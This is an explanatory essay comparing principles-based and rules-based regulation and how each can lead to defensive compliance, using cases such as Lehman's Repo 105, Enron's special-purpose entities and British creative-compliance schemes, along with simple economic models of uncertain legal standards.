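# Principles-based and rules-based regulation, and how each can lead to defensive compliance

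## What is the difference between a rule and a principle?

Regulators can write binding requirements for firms as rules or as principles. A rule fixes in advance what a firm must do, so an inspector can check compliance with little judgment. A principle is also binding, but it is a general requirement in evaluative words such as "fair", "adequate" or "reasonable", and the firm has to work out what those words mean for its own business. Regulation is usually called principles-based when principles dominate the rulebook, the way officials supervise firms, or both.

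Governments have long argued over whether to regulate financial services, accounting, tax and industrial safety through rules or principles. They now face the same choice with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. Either approach can lead to defensive compliance, in which managers choose measures to protect themselves or the firm from blame, whether or not those measures reduce the hazard.

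### One duty written three ways

The legal scholar Julia Black, in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), illustrated the difference with stockbrokers' duty to carry out their customers' orders promptly. The example comes from *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (2007), an earlier article she wrote with Hopper and Band, two lawyers in private practice. The versions of this duty, in slightly simplified wording, are as follows.

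- As a bright-line rule (a rule with one simple, usually numerical, test): a firm must carry out every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day.
- As a principle: a firm must have due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly.
- As a detailed rule: a firm must carry out customers' orders within one business day in certain circumstances. Definitions of "customer" and "order" follow, then a restriction to certain kinds of dealing and a list of situations in which the firm may take longer.

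The examples are hypothetical, but they show what a drafter gains and gives up with each form. They are not strict equivalents, because a duty of fairness covers far more than the timing of trades.

An inspector can check compliance with the bright-line rule by measuring time and counting securities. Making the rule this easy to check reduces what Black calls congruence, the fit between a requirement and its author's aim. The aim here is fair treatment, and order size is a poor way to identify the customers who need a deadline. A firm can also avoid the deadline by bundling several small orders into a large one, which is an example of creative compliance (obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose).

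The principle has the closest fit because its requirement is the purpose itself, so a firm cannot get around it by bundling orders. The principle contains a single condition, but to check whether a broker treated a customer fairly, an inspector may have to look at the state of the market, the customer's instructions and what the broker told the customer about delays. Black observes that such a principle can be as complex to apply as the detailed rule.

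If the drafter picks the right conditions, a detailed rule can fit its purpose almost as well as a principle while giving the firm much more guidance. But everyone needs more information to apply it, and any list of conditions leaves gaps that a firm can exploit.

The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* also treats how well each approach is expected to fit the regulator's objective as a fundamental consideration in choosing between the two.

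### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule can fit its purpose badly by covering too much or too little. It is over-inclusive if it applies to conduct that does not conflict with its purpose. Suppose a customer wants to sell 8,000 shares in a small company whose shares are rarely traded. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so a careful broker would spread the sale over three days. The one-day rule forbids this, so the customer loses money even though the rule is meant to protect customers.

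A rule is under-inclusive if it does not cover conduct it was meant to prevent. For example, five traders in Citigroup's London office built an electronic programme to place sell orders in several European bond markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds and then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices, disrupting a number of markets for days. Black recounts that they broke no specific rule, because the rule-writers had not imagined the strategy. But principles can be enforced too. In 2005 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, penalised the bank solely for breaching two principles, one on due care and diligence and one on responsible organisation and risk management. Citigroup paid a £4 million fine and gave up £9.96 million in profit.

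Principles can still produce wrong results, but the errors come from officials' judgment rather than from the drafting. An official who applies "fair" too strictly penalises harmless conduct, and one who applies it too leniently allows harm. Neither error can be detected by reading the text of the principle.

### Why precision does not guarantee certainty

Black thinks that fairly precise rules can help people reach a common understanding of what the law requires, but that beyond a certain point, more precision makes the law less certain. As drafters add conditions, the rule becomes more complex, gaps appear between the conditions, and some provisions start to conflict with others. In the broker's case, a drafter might fix the over-inclusion by adding an exception for shares that are hard to sell. The rule would then fit better, but the firm could now argue over which shares are hard to sell.

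On her account, a requirement is certain when the firm, the regulator and any tribunal that might decide the case all interpret it the same way, and nobody can tell from the wording alone whether they do. For example, the rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, did not specify what proportion of a company's shares had to be available to the public on admission. But the exchange worked to a rule of thumb of at least 10%, and the advisers who guided companies onto the market knew it. For them, the requirement was about as certain as a bright-line rule. A newcomer reading only the rulebook could not have found the number.

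Black argues from the structure of language and from cases like this one. She does not measure how often firms guess wrong under each form, so her claim is best taken only as a reason to doubt the usual assumption.

### The rulebook and the practice of supervision

The AIM example suggests that what regulators do can differ from what they write. Much of a regime's character depends on supervision, the continuing oversight by officials who can demand information and challenge a firm's judgments before harm occurs. Black therefore distinguishes "formal" principles-based regulation, where principles appear in the rulebook, from "substantive" principles-based regulation, where officials act in the way people associate with principles. She calls a regime with both "full" principles-based regulation.

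She lists five practices that can mark the substantive kind, any or all of which may be present:

- Officials and firms settle the meaning of requirements through repeated discussion, with an eye to purpose.
- Enforcement generally starts with negotiation and escalates to penalties if the firm does not put things right.
- Officials concentrate on outcomes.
- Firms carry more of the responsibility for working out how a requirement applies to them.
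- Officials examine the firm's internal systems of management and control.

None of these strictly requires principles in the text, except possibly the shift in responsibility. For example, British Columbia's securities regulator rewrote its law around principles in 2004. The bill received Royal Assent but never came into force because of wider disputes over reforming Canadian securities regulation. The regulator changed its methods of monitoring and enforcement anyway, so it ended up regulating in a principles-based way without a principles-based law in force.

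Accounting is the reverse case. After the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, British accounting regulators presented their system as principles-based and so avoided much of the political damage their American counterparts suffered. Black draws on work by the legal scholar David Kershaw, who compared the relevant provisions in the two countries and found almost identical mixtures of principles and rules. The American texts contained principles, but people did not apply them in a principles-based way.

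Some scholars go further and doubt that the labels mean anything. Lawrence Cunningham, an American professor of corporate law, has argued that principles and rules do not really differ, and that even if they did, the difference would be of little use in describing a regime as a whole. Black accepts much of this. She agrees that a principle is, in strictly legal terms, a kind of rule, and that having principles does not determine how officials will enforce them. She therefore argues for describing text and practice separately. That seems right, so anyone who credits or blames "principles" for a regulator's record has to show whether the text or the practice was responsible.

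In practice, rulebooks mix rules and principles. The FSA was the best-known advocate of principles in its day, but its handbook also had several thousand pages alongside its eleven Principles for Business. Black favours a layered structure like this, in which detailed rules specify what principles require in particular areas and principles cover the gaps the rules leave.

### What each form costs

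The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when a law is given its content. "Standard" is the usual American term for what is here called a principle. The lawmaker decides most of a rule's content before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides a standard's content afterwards. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write, because the lawmaker must investigate the activity and settle the answer in advance. Standards tend to cost more to apply, because each firm has to predict the answer and each tribunal has to work it out.

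A small example with invented numbers shows how this plays out. Say a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone uses it, where a "use" is any occasion on which a firm or a tribunal must decide what the law requires. A standard costs 10 to write and 4 per use. After *n* uses the total costs are:

- rule: 100 + *n*
- standard: 10 + 4*n*

The rule and the standard cost the same when 90 = 3*n*, which is at 30 uses, where each has cost 130. The standard is cheaper below that number and the rule is cheaper above it. After 10 uses the rule has cost 110 and the standard 50, while after 100 uses the rule has cost 200 and the standard 410. So a rule suits a situation that recurs often in much the same form, like a routine share order, and a standard suits one that is rare or differs each time.

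The break-even point depends on the assumptions. Regulators often publish guidance, which is non-binding text explaining how they interpret a requirement. If guidance and decided cases cut the standard's cost per use from 4 to 2, and the guidance itself cost nothing, the rule would become cheaper only after 90 uses. Change in the regulated activity also favours the standard. If technology changed so fast that the regulator had to write a new rule after every 20 uses, each batch of 20 would cost 120 under the rule. Under the standard, the first batch would cost 90 and each later one 80, so the rule would always be more expensive.

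Kaplow considers compliance as well as cost. Where firms can find out more cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply than under a standard whose content is decided later. He also separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. This helps with Black's examples, because the bright-line rule and the detailed rule differ in complexity, but the drafter has settled the content of both beforehand. The numerical example leaves out the harm caused when firms do the wrong thing. That omission hardly matters for late share orders, but in an industry where one failure could kill hundreds of people, the harm would probably outweigh every drafting cost in the comparison.

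### Goals, outcomes and management plans

Other fields use other names for flexible regulation, and the names overlap. Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, has sorted them by whether a requirement commands an action (means) or a result (ends), and whether it addresses one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 American study of safety regulation in high-hazard industries, adapted his scheme.

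| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor to the problem ("micro") | Install a particular type of valve. Usual label: prescriptive regulation | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level. Usual label: performance-based regulation |
| The whole problem ("macro") | Analyse the site's risks, then write and follow a safety plan. Usual labels: management-based, goal-based or safety-case regulation | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. Usual labels: general duty, outcome-based regulation, liability for harm |

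The valve requirement lies at the rule end of the spectrum, the general duty at the principle end, and management-based regulation between them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this middle approach in *Management-Based Regulation* and described it as directing organisations to plan towards public goals while leaving them flexibility in how to reach those goals. The firm must analyse its own risks and must write and follow its own plan for controlling them. It chooses the content of the plan, but the National Academies point out that such requirements prescribe a great deal because they tell firms how to manage themselves, although people often call the approach the opposite of prescription.

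Goal-setting regulation is the nearest counterpart in safety law to principles-based regulation. The law sets a safety goal, and the operator chooses the means of meeting it and must justify them, often in a safety case, a written argument that the installation is safe enough to run. Despite its name, the National Academies classify it as regulating means rather than goals. That makes sense in that the operator must produce the analysis and justification before any accident.

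Outcomes-based regulation judges firms by the results they produce, and the FSA adopted that label for its own approach in 2009. Requirements about outcomes, like requirements about means, can be precise or can leave much to the firm's judgement. Officials can enforce a numerical limit on sulphur dioxide much as they would a bright-line rule, whereas a requirement to treat customers fairly leaves the firm to judge what is fair. Black notes that precise targets invite the same gaming as detailed rules, and she cites studies of hospitals that manipulated the figures central government used to judge them.

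Each type of regulation depends on conditions that may not hold. Officials can easily check that a valve is in place, but the valve may have little to do with the eventual accident. Officials reviewing a management plan need enough expertise to recognise a bad one. The National Academies warn that liability for harm may not deter a firm that believes no accident will happen, or one that would go bankrupt before it paid.

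### What makes compliance defensive

A firm has good reason to think about its own protection. In the United States, for instance, prosecutors and courts consider a company's compliance programme when they determine its liability. NYU's *Retheorizing Compliance* (2025) describes the "traditional, defensive view" that compliance exists to insulate a company from legal action. It gives the example of a company whose leading AI ethics and compliance programme protects customers and employees, and will also protect the company if a new administration cracks down on irresponsible use of AI. If the crackdown never comes, executives may ask why they spent so much to avoid a liability that never arose, and the compliance department loses standing for having overestimated the risk. These executives count only the liability they avoided and ignore any harm the programme spared customers.

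Defensive compliance is easy to confuse with box-ticking, which means completing the required steps without asking whether they reduce the risk. At a chemical plant that must assess its risks every year, a manager who ticks boxes changes the date on last year's assessment and files it. A defensive manager may put in far more effort. He hires the best-known consultancy in the industry over a smaller one that knows the plant better, because nobody would criticise the choice after an accident. He also has two more executives sign the report so that no one person answers for it. He has thought hard, but about the risk to himself and his employer. The two habits often occur together, since a completed checklist is convenient to show an investigator.

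Fraud requires deception, as when a manager certifies an inspection that never took place. Everything in a defensive manager's file may be true, and the firm may have met every legal requirement, so a regulator cannot deal with defensive compliance simply by catching liars.

Motive is hard to observe because a firm that cares about safety and a firm that cares about avoiding blame will often do the same thing. They act differently when improving safety conflicts with protecting the firm from blame. Suppose the plant's engineers propose an optional test that might reveal a fault nobody has asked about. A firm trying to reduce the hazard has a reason to run the test, but a defensive firm may reason that a bad result would put it on notice of the fault and leave it in a weaker position in court than if it had never looked.

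Defensive compliance does more harm when the requirement is a poor fit for the hazard. If the fit is close, a firm that wants only to avoid blame will still take most of the measures that reduce the danger. If the fit is loose, what the firm does instead depends on whether it faces a rule or a principle. It can avoid blame under a bright-line rule by meeting the specified number. Under a principle, it faces interpretive risk, the chance that a regulator or court will later reject its reading, so it does whatever it expects them to accept.

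## How do detailed rules lead to box-ticking and loophole-seeking?

A detailed rule gives a firm something definite to satisfy. Regulators and investors usually cannot directly observe what they care about, such as whether a bank could survive heavy losses, so they rely on a measurable proxy, such as a ratio in the bank's quarterly accounts. The proxy may work well as long as nobody has much reason to manipulate it. But once managers set targets for it and judge their staff by it, staff will look for the easiest way to improve the number, which may not reduce the risk.

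### Lehman's quarter-end accounts

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers did this on a very large scale before it collapsed in September 2008. From mid-2007, investment banks were under market pressure to reduce their leverage, meaning their assets relative to their own capital. Lehman could have done so by selling assets, but many of its property holdings and loans would have sold only at a heavy loss. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), the examiner's report in its bankruptcy, describes how the bank lowered the ratio with transactions its staff called Repo 105.

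In an ordinary repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back at a set time. Accountants treat this as a loan, so both the securities and the debt stay on the bank's balance sheet. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash (or $108 of shares, in a variant called Repo 108). Lehman relied on this larger-than-usual margin to record the deal as a sale.

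Some invented figures show the effect, ignoring the extra margin:

1. A bank has $340 billion of assets, $320 billion of debts and $20 billion of its own capital. Its leverage is 340 / 20 = 17.
2. It hands over $40 billion of bonds for $40 billion of cash and records a sale. Its assets still total $340 billion.
3. It uses the cash to repay $40 billion of other debts. It now has $300 billion of assets, and its leverage is 300 / 20 = 15.
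4. The quarter ends, and these are the figures it reports.
5. A few days later it borrows $40 billion and buys the bonds back, and its leverage returns to 17.

With an ordinary repo, a new $40 billion debt would have replaced the one the bank repaid, and its leverage would have stayed at 17 throughout. These are Lehman's actual figures, with Repo 108 included:

| Quarter | Moved off the balance sheet | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
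|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| First quarter 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Second quarter 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Papers prepared by Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, usually counted an item as material if it moved net leverage by just 0.1.

A Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo using the same securities, so it made little sense as a way to borrow. Even the witnesses who mentioned funding agreed that the main goal was to meet balance-sheet targets, which senior managers set. In emails that Valukas collected, the head of one trading group asked a colleague in February 2008 for another $2 billion reduction and wrote that cost was irrelevant. In May the colleague told him that "anything that moves is getting 105'd".

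Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to support the sale treatment under American law. It obtained an opinion under English law from Linklaters, a London firm. Lehman's American businesses then sent their securities to its London arm, which carried out the deals.

Valukas left open whether the transactions technically complied with the American accounting standard. He concluded that, either way, there was enough evidence to bring claims over misleading accounts, because Lehman had never disclosed the practice. So a general duty to disclose important obligations covered conduct that the detailed standard may have allowed.

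### How closing one loophole opens another

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants, regulators and business people to explain how creative compliance works. Advisers search a rule for omissions, exemptions a client can arrange to qualify for, and thresholds the client can stay just below. For example, when the UK government proposed to charge value added tax on household fuel, some institutions, including student residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax and sold the institutions hot water, which was not taxed.

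Lawmakers often respond to a loophole by adding another rule, but advisers can then look for gaps in the new wording. Some financial firms avoided national insurance contributions, a British payroll charge, by paying large bonuses in shares that staff could sell immediately. The government extended the charge to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Employers then switched to fine wine, which staff could also sell immediately but which was not traded on one.

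Each fix also makes the law harder to apply. Doubling the number of conditions roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might conflict, from 45 pairs with ten conditions to 190 with twenty. A large company can pay lawyers to search the conditions for an advantage, while a small one may struggle just to find out what it has to do.

The British rules on subsidiaries went through a similar cycle. A parent company has to include the profits and debts of its subsidiaries in its group accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of its board. In the 1980s many large companies set up "orphan subsidiaries", which they controlled but which met neither test. One simple version worked like this:

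- A took half of the shares and its bank took the other half, so A did not own more than half.
- A and the bank each appointed half of the directors, so A did not control the composition of the board.
- A's directors had two votes each and the bank's directors had one. On a board of four, A would win every vote by four to two.

A could then use B for risky or heavily indebted ventures and keep the losses and debts out of its group accounts. This made the group look stronger, which helped its share price, its ability to borrow and its managers' performance-related pay.

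An earlier prosecution had helped to create the device. In the Argyll case of 1981, prosecutors won against directors who had included in their group accounts a company that they said they effectively controlled but had not finished buying. The Department of Trade then stressed that companies had to follow the legal definitions strictly. Advisers later cited the case and the statement to argue that the law required directors to leave an orphan subsidiary, and therefore its debts, out of the group accounts.

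Parliament adopted a broader test of actual control in 1989 and refused to define it further. Companies responded by setting up 50-50 joint ventures and claiming that neither partner exercised control, so the ventures stayed off both partners' accounts.

McBarnet concludes that creative compliance depends on people's attitude to the law as well as on its wording. A company has to treat the law as material to work on, and pay someone to do the work. This can be a good investment for a company worried about blame, because if a court rejects the scheme, the company may lose the case but usually avoids the penalties and stigma of fraud, since it tried to apply the law rather than ignore it. McBarnet has called this protection "fraud insurance". Her interviews show how such schemes work and that well-known companies used them, but they don't establish what proportion of companies did.

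### Enron and the 3% test

Enron is the best-known case in the argument over American accounting rules. Many of its deals involved special-purpose entities (SPEs), separate companies or partnerships set up for a particular transaction. Enron could leave an SPE's assets and debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the SPE, invested at least 3% of the value of the SPE's assets, and kept that money at risk.

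An SPE with $100 million of assets therefore needed only $3 million from an outsider. An accountant could easily check the percentage but could learn little from it about who would bear the losses on the other $97 million.

Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) examined these deals for Enron's board in *Report of Investigation*. One of the most damaging began with JEDI, a $500 million partnership between Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. The partners shared control, so Enron did not have to show JEDI's debt on its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS so that the fund would invest in a larger partnership. But without a new partner, Enron would have had to bring JEDI into its accounts.

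Enron helped Michael Kopper, one of its employees, set up an entity called Chewco to buy the stake. Chewco needed an outside investor to put in the 3%, but Enron and Kopper could not find one. They financed the purchase almost entirely with debt, and Enron still left both Chewco and JEDI off its balance sheet.

In this case, Enron broke the rule rather than finding a way around it. When Enron and its auditor, Andersen, reviewed Chewco closely in 2001, they concluded that it had failed the test, and Enron had to correct its accounts back to 1997. The correction, which also covered a smaller SPE, added between $561 million and $711 million to Enron's reported debt in each year from 1997 to 2000 and cut its 1999 profit of $893 million by $248 million. Hart Energy, a trade publisher, attributed about 80% of the SPE-related correction to Chewco. It also reported Andersen's explanation that its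 audit team had apparently not received critical information.

The better argument against the 3% test is that it would have let Enron keep the same debt off its balance sheet if a genuine outsider had put in the small sum required and taken control.

Enron's later "Raptor" entities come closer to loophole-seeking. A partnership run by Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, supplied the outside equity intended to keep the Raptors off Enron's balance sheet. The Raptors promised to pay Enron if some of its investments lost value, and Enron recorded gains on these promises to offset its losses. But Enron had funded the Raptors mainly with its own shares, so it was in effect insuring itself. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in reported pre-tax earnings. When the investments and Enron's share price fell together, two of the Raptors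 could no longer cover their promises.

Powers and colleagues thought some of this accounting was probably wrong too, despite the effort put into the structures. They could not compel anyone to testify, and Fastow and Kopper declined to answer most or all of their questions, so the report is more reliable on what Enron did than on why it did it.

### Were American rules to blame?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued that America's rules-based accounting system conditioned people to check whether accounts complied with the rules, and that this made it easier for Enron's managers to mislead investors.

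Kershaw found the British and American provisions almost identical, and he rejects the claim that principles saved the UK from a scandal like Enron. In *Evading Enron* (2005), he adds that this claim did harm by diverting British reformers from some of the most important lessons of the American scandal.

If the texts were so similar, any difference probably lay in how people applied them. Andersen audited Enron's accounts but also helped design the transactions, and it billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships on top of its normal audit fees. *Rules, Principles, and the American Accounting Crisis* likewise attributes the loss of confidence in 2002 to auditors becoming less independent. An auditor with so much at stake might have been just as accommodating under a principle.

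Principles do not seem to have done much to restrain companies in Britain either. UK company law had an overriding requirement that accounts give "a true and fair view", but McBarnet found that, as of 2001, the panel that policed company accounts had never used it to stop creative compliance.

Kershaw's comparison is a strong argument against crediting British principles, but it cannot show that British accountants applied their provisions better, because the UK may have just been lucky.

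### Checklists as protection from blame

A detailed procedure can also protect the person who completes it, even if the hazard remains. Suppose a bank clerk has to collect a passport, a proof of address and a form stating where a new customer's money came from. One customer provides all three, but his explanation of the money makes no sense. If the clerk opens the account and the money turns out to be stolen, her file shows that she did everything the procedure required. If she turns him away and he was honest, she has lost the bank business and has no document to justify her decision. She is ticking boxes if she opens the account without noticing the odd explanation, and complying defensively if she notices it but relies on the file anyway.

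In *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to accountants, Power (2004) argued that whole organisations increasingly behave this way. He distinguished primary risk, the harm an organisation is supposed to control, from secondary risk, the blame and losses it or its staff will suffer if something goes wrong. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is losing money or reputation as a result.

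Organisations manage secondary risk by creating documented procedures, so they can later prove they acted properly. As the procedures become more detailed, staff worry more about being seen to break them and get distracted from the primary risk. Power thinks it matters little whether a procedure comes from the law, a voluntary code or the organisation itself.

He mentions press predictions that accountants and lawyers would respond to new British money-laundering regulations by sending a wave of "defensive" reports to the National Criminal Intelligence Service. Such reports protect the sender, but investigators would have to find the serious cases among them. He also notes that references for university students had become so bland that employers were hiring consultants to investigate candidates instead.

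Power considers these choices rational. An accountant who stops protecting herself bears the risk of blame alone, while most of the benefit goes to others, so nobody has much reason to go first. He doubts that even changing liability law would make much difference, because defensive habits have become part of how organisations operate.

Power's evidence is examples rather than measurements, and the wave of money-laundering reports was only a forecast when he spoke. His argument also applies beyond detailed rules, since much of the paperwork he describes grew up under regulators who set broad frameworks and relied on firms' own systems of control. Detailed rules probably make the problem worse, because they provide a ready-made checklist and an obvious point at which to stop, but people who fear blame can write their own checklists even without detailed rules.

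American law can reward firms for box-ticking, because having a compliance programme may reduce or remove a firm's liability. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that there is little evidence that such programmes deter misconduct. If she is right, firms can gain legal protection by adopting programmes that may not deter misconduct.

Enron's board knew that Fastow had a conflict of interest because he ran partnerships that traded with the company, and it relied on a growing list of controls to manage this. The chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer had to review and approve every deal with the partnerships. According to Powers and colleagues, neither man ignored his responsibilities, but both interpreted them very narrowly and examined the deals less thoroughly than the board believed. The board's committees also held annual reviews,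 but these seem to have involved only brief presentations.

### What detailed rules do well

Firms can find out in advance what a detailed rule requires. When British courts began to look past the legal form of tax-avoidance schemes in the 1980s, solicitors' and accountants' bodies complained that the new approach was uncertain and retrospective and gave officials too much power. McBarnet takes the concern about uncertainty seriously, but points out that the courts were responding to people who had abused more specific rules. Some of the objectors had clients who wanted to avoid tax, but they could still be right about fairness. A firm that wants to comply should be able to learn what the law is before it acts.

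A fixed rule also makes arbitrary enforcement harder. An official who dislikes one company cannot easily hold it to a stricter limit than its competitors if the limit is a published number. A firm that breaks the rule also has less room to argue. Once reviewers looked properly at Chewco, they did not have to debate whether its accounts were fair, because no independent investor had put in the 3%.

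Rules can help most where compliance staff are weak. Black thinks that principles-based regulation can strengthen a firm's compliance systems only if they are already strong, and she cites research suggesting that these systems are the least developed part of financial institutions' internal controls. If a stockbroker must carry out small orders within one business day, a junior compliance officer can tell the head of trading that holding such an order for three days breaks the rules. If the firm only has to treat its customers fairly, she must persuade him that the delay is unfair, even though he knows the market better and can complain to her boss.

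Government inspectors can be in the same position. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, draws on the legal scholar Robert Baldwin's point that officials can negotiate with firms that understand their duties and want to meet them, which is easier under principles. Bright-line rules work better against firms that neither know what they should do nor want to do it. Rules work less well against McBarnet's companies, which may be just as unwilling to comply with the law's purpose but can afford excellent advice on its wording.

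Even a clear limit may not help staff if the people who want to exceed it are also in charge of it. In January 2008, Lehman's own quarter-end cap on Repo 105 and Repo 108 deals was $25 billion. The bank exceeded it by about $25 billion in each of the next two quarters. Martin Kelly, its global financial controller, told two successive chief financial officers that the deals had no economic substance and could damage the bank's reputation, but he needed someone with the power to enforce the cap.

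## How can open principles produce both evasion and excessive caution?

A principle sets no numerical limit, so a firm has to predict what officials will accept. This creates interpretive risk. Black counts a reading as wrong if the final decision-maker does not share it, so a firm can read a principle sensibly and in good faith and still be wrong.

In the British pensions scandal, firms missold personal pensions for years without any regulator taking action. The Securities and Investments Board, the FSA's predecessor, then ordered firms to review the sales. It relied on requirements that firms know their customers and give suitable advice, which were technically rules but read like principles. Critics accused the board of applying these requirements retrospectively. Black thinks that in a different political climate, or with less robust managers, a regulator might have been wary of acting.

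Other firms could draw opposite lessons from this. One might conclude that it is safer to do more than seems necessary, because officials can later penalise what they now tolerate. Another might notice that officials tolerated the sales for years and decide to do as little as it can defend.

### A model of an uncertain standard

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out how a profit-maximising firm responds when it does not know what a court will require. Later economists usually cite their journal article on the same problem, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

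In a simplified version of the model, a firm decides how much to spend on safety, *x*. The regulator later applies a standard that the firm could not know exactly in advance. If the firm has spent less than the standard requires, it pays a penalty. The firm chooses *x* to make this total as small as possible:

*x* + *D* × P(the regulator judges *x* inadequate)

Here *D* is the expected penalty for an adverse judgment and P is the probability of one. Suppose the right amount to spend is £10 million and the regulator gets this right on average, but the standard it applies follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around £10 million. The standard deviation measures how uncertain the firm is. If it is £1 million, the firm can be about 95% sure that the standard will fall between £8 million and £12 million. These are the firm's best choices, in millions of pounds:

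| Penalty | Standard deviation | Spending | Chance of a penalty | Spending plus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 (a clear rule) | 10.0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 12.0 | 2% | 12.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 14.2 | 8% | 15.8 |
| 20 | 8 | 0 | 89% | 17.9 |
| 11 | 0 (a clear rule) | 10.0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | almost 100% | 11.0 |

An extra £1 of spending pays for itself only if it cuts the expected penalty by more than £1. With a penalty of £20 million and a standard deviation of £1 million, each extra £1 spent around £10 million cuts the expected penalty by about £8, because the standard probably lies close to that amount. The firm keeps spending until the saving drops to £1, at about £12.0 million. With a standard deviation of £3 million, the likely standards spread over a wider range, and the firm keeps spending until £14.2 million.

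With a standard deviation of £8 million, an extra £1 of spending saves the most when the firm is spending £10 million, and even there it saves slightly less than £1. No amount of spending pays for itself, so the firm spends nothing. (A bell curve this wide includes some standards below zero, which is unrealistic, but excluding them would not change the firm's choice.) Spending peaks at nearly £15 million when the standard deviation is about £5 million, then drops abruptly to zero soon after the standard deviation passes £6 million.

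A firm facing an £11 million penalty would obey a clear rule that costs £10 million to follow. But if the required spending is uncertain, with a mean of £10 million and a standard deviation of only £1 million, the firm's best attempt at compliance would cost about £12.2 million, including the remaining risk of a penalty. Spending nothing on compliance and paying the £11 million would be cheaper.

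The same principle can make one firm too cautious and another careless, even though the regulator is right on average. Calfee and Craswell emphasise this because earlier writers had suggested that legal errors affect behaviour only if they are biased in one direction.

Uncertainty also leaves the firm worse off. Its total cost in the third row is £15.8 million, so it would prefer a clear rule requiring £15 million. Baker and Raskolnikov use a similar argument in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clearer law and will accept less favourable rules to get it. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), they link the harm to "targeted" enforcement, in which enforcement becomes more likely as departures from the law get bigger.

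### Penalties that grow with the shortfall

In the example, a firm that falls £1 short pays the same penalty as one that spends nothing. This sudden jump in the penalty causes much of the excess caution. Calfee and Craswell also consider penalties that cover only the additional harm a violation causes. The penalty for a slight violation is then almost zero, so the firm has no reason to leave a wide margin of safety. In their analysis, such a penalty leads only to undercompliance.

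The same figures show why. Suppose the firm pays £1 for every £1 it falls short. An extra £1 of spending saves £1 if the standard turns out to require more than the firm has already spent, and nothing otherwise. On average it saves less than £1, so the firm spends nothing. If the firm pays £2 for every £1 instead, it spends exactly £10 million, whether the standard deviation is £1 million, £3 million or £8 million, because at that point its next £1 has an even chance of saving £2.

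Calfee and Craswell derive the general formula, which divides the penalty by the probability of punishment at the right level of spending. Here that probability is one half, so the penalty doubles. The formula does not work for a fixed fine. It also requires officials to measure how far a firm fell short. They could measure the money a firm failed to spend, but they could hardly measure unfairness.

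### What the model leaves out

In the model, the firm is a single decision-maker, but real managers have their own reasons to fear blame. A compliance director who approves too little spending may lose her job, while shareholders bear most of the cost if she approves too much. Suppose she weighs each £1 the firm spends as only 50p but gives the £20 million penalty its full weight. With a standard deviation of £8 million, she would choose to spend about £19.4 million, although the shareholders would do best if the firm spent nothing. Calfee and Craswell show in an appendix that risk aversion also pushes firms towards overcompliance, at least where violators pay for all the harm.

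The model also assumes that every pound a firm spends makes it safer, but some of the money goes on evidence, such as a consultant's report or a record of meetings. If a report persuades officials more than a repair would, a firm that wants to minimise its total cost will buy the report. The firm that spends £14.2 million may therefore be less safe than one that spends £10 million entirely on repairs.

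Finally, the standard in the model does not depend on what other firms do, but real officials often compare firms with one another. The FSA, for example, published examples of good and poor practice partly so that firms could measure themselves against their industry. If every competitor spends £14.2 million, a firm that spends £10 million may look negligent, even if £10 million was the right amount.

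Economists also disagree about whether clearer law would increase compliance. *Probabilistic Compliance* proposes a framework in which less uncertainty tends to make firms take more compliant positions, while the market for legal advice tends to erode compliance over time. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that vague standards can increase compliance by hiding how little capacity the state has to enforce them. If a firm openly exceeds a numerical limit and nothing happens, others learn that enforcement is weak, but if its conduct was only arguably unfair, they cannot tell whether officials were unable to act or thought the conduct was fair.

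### From a principle to an unwritten rule

Firms that fear interpretive risk can gradually turn a principle into something very like a detailed rulebook. A hypothetical regulator that requires insurers to settle claims "promptly" might see it happen like this:

1. The regulator penalises one insurer for delays that were common across the industry. Other insurers worry that officials will judge them in hindsight too.
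2. They ask what "promptly" means. The regulator publishes guidance saying that 20 working days will usually be prompt, although longer may sometimes be acceptable.
3. Compliance officers write 20 days into their manuals as a limit, because nobody wants to have to defend 25.
4. Consultants sell dozens of insurers the same claims procedure, built around 20 days.
5. Supervisors get used to seeing 20 days and question any insurer that does something else.

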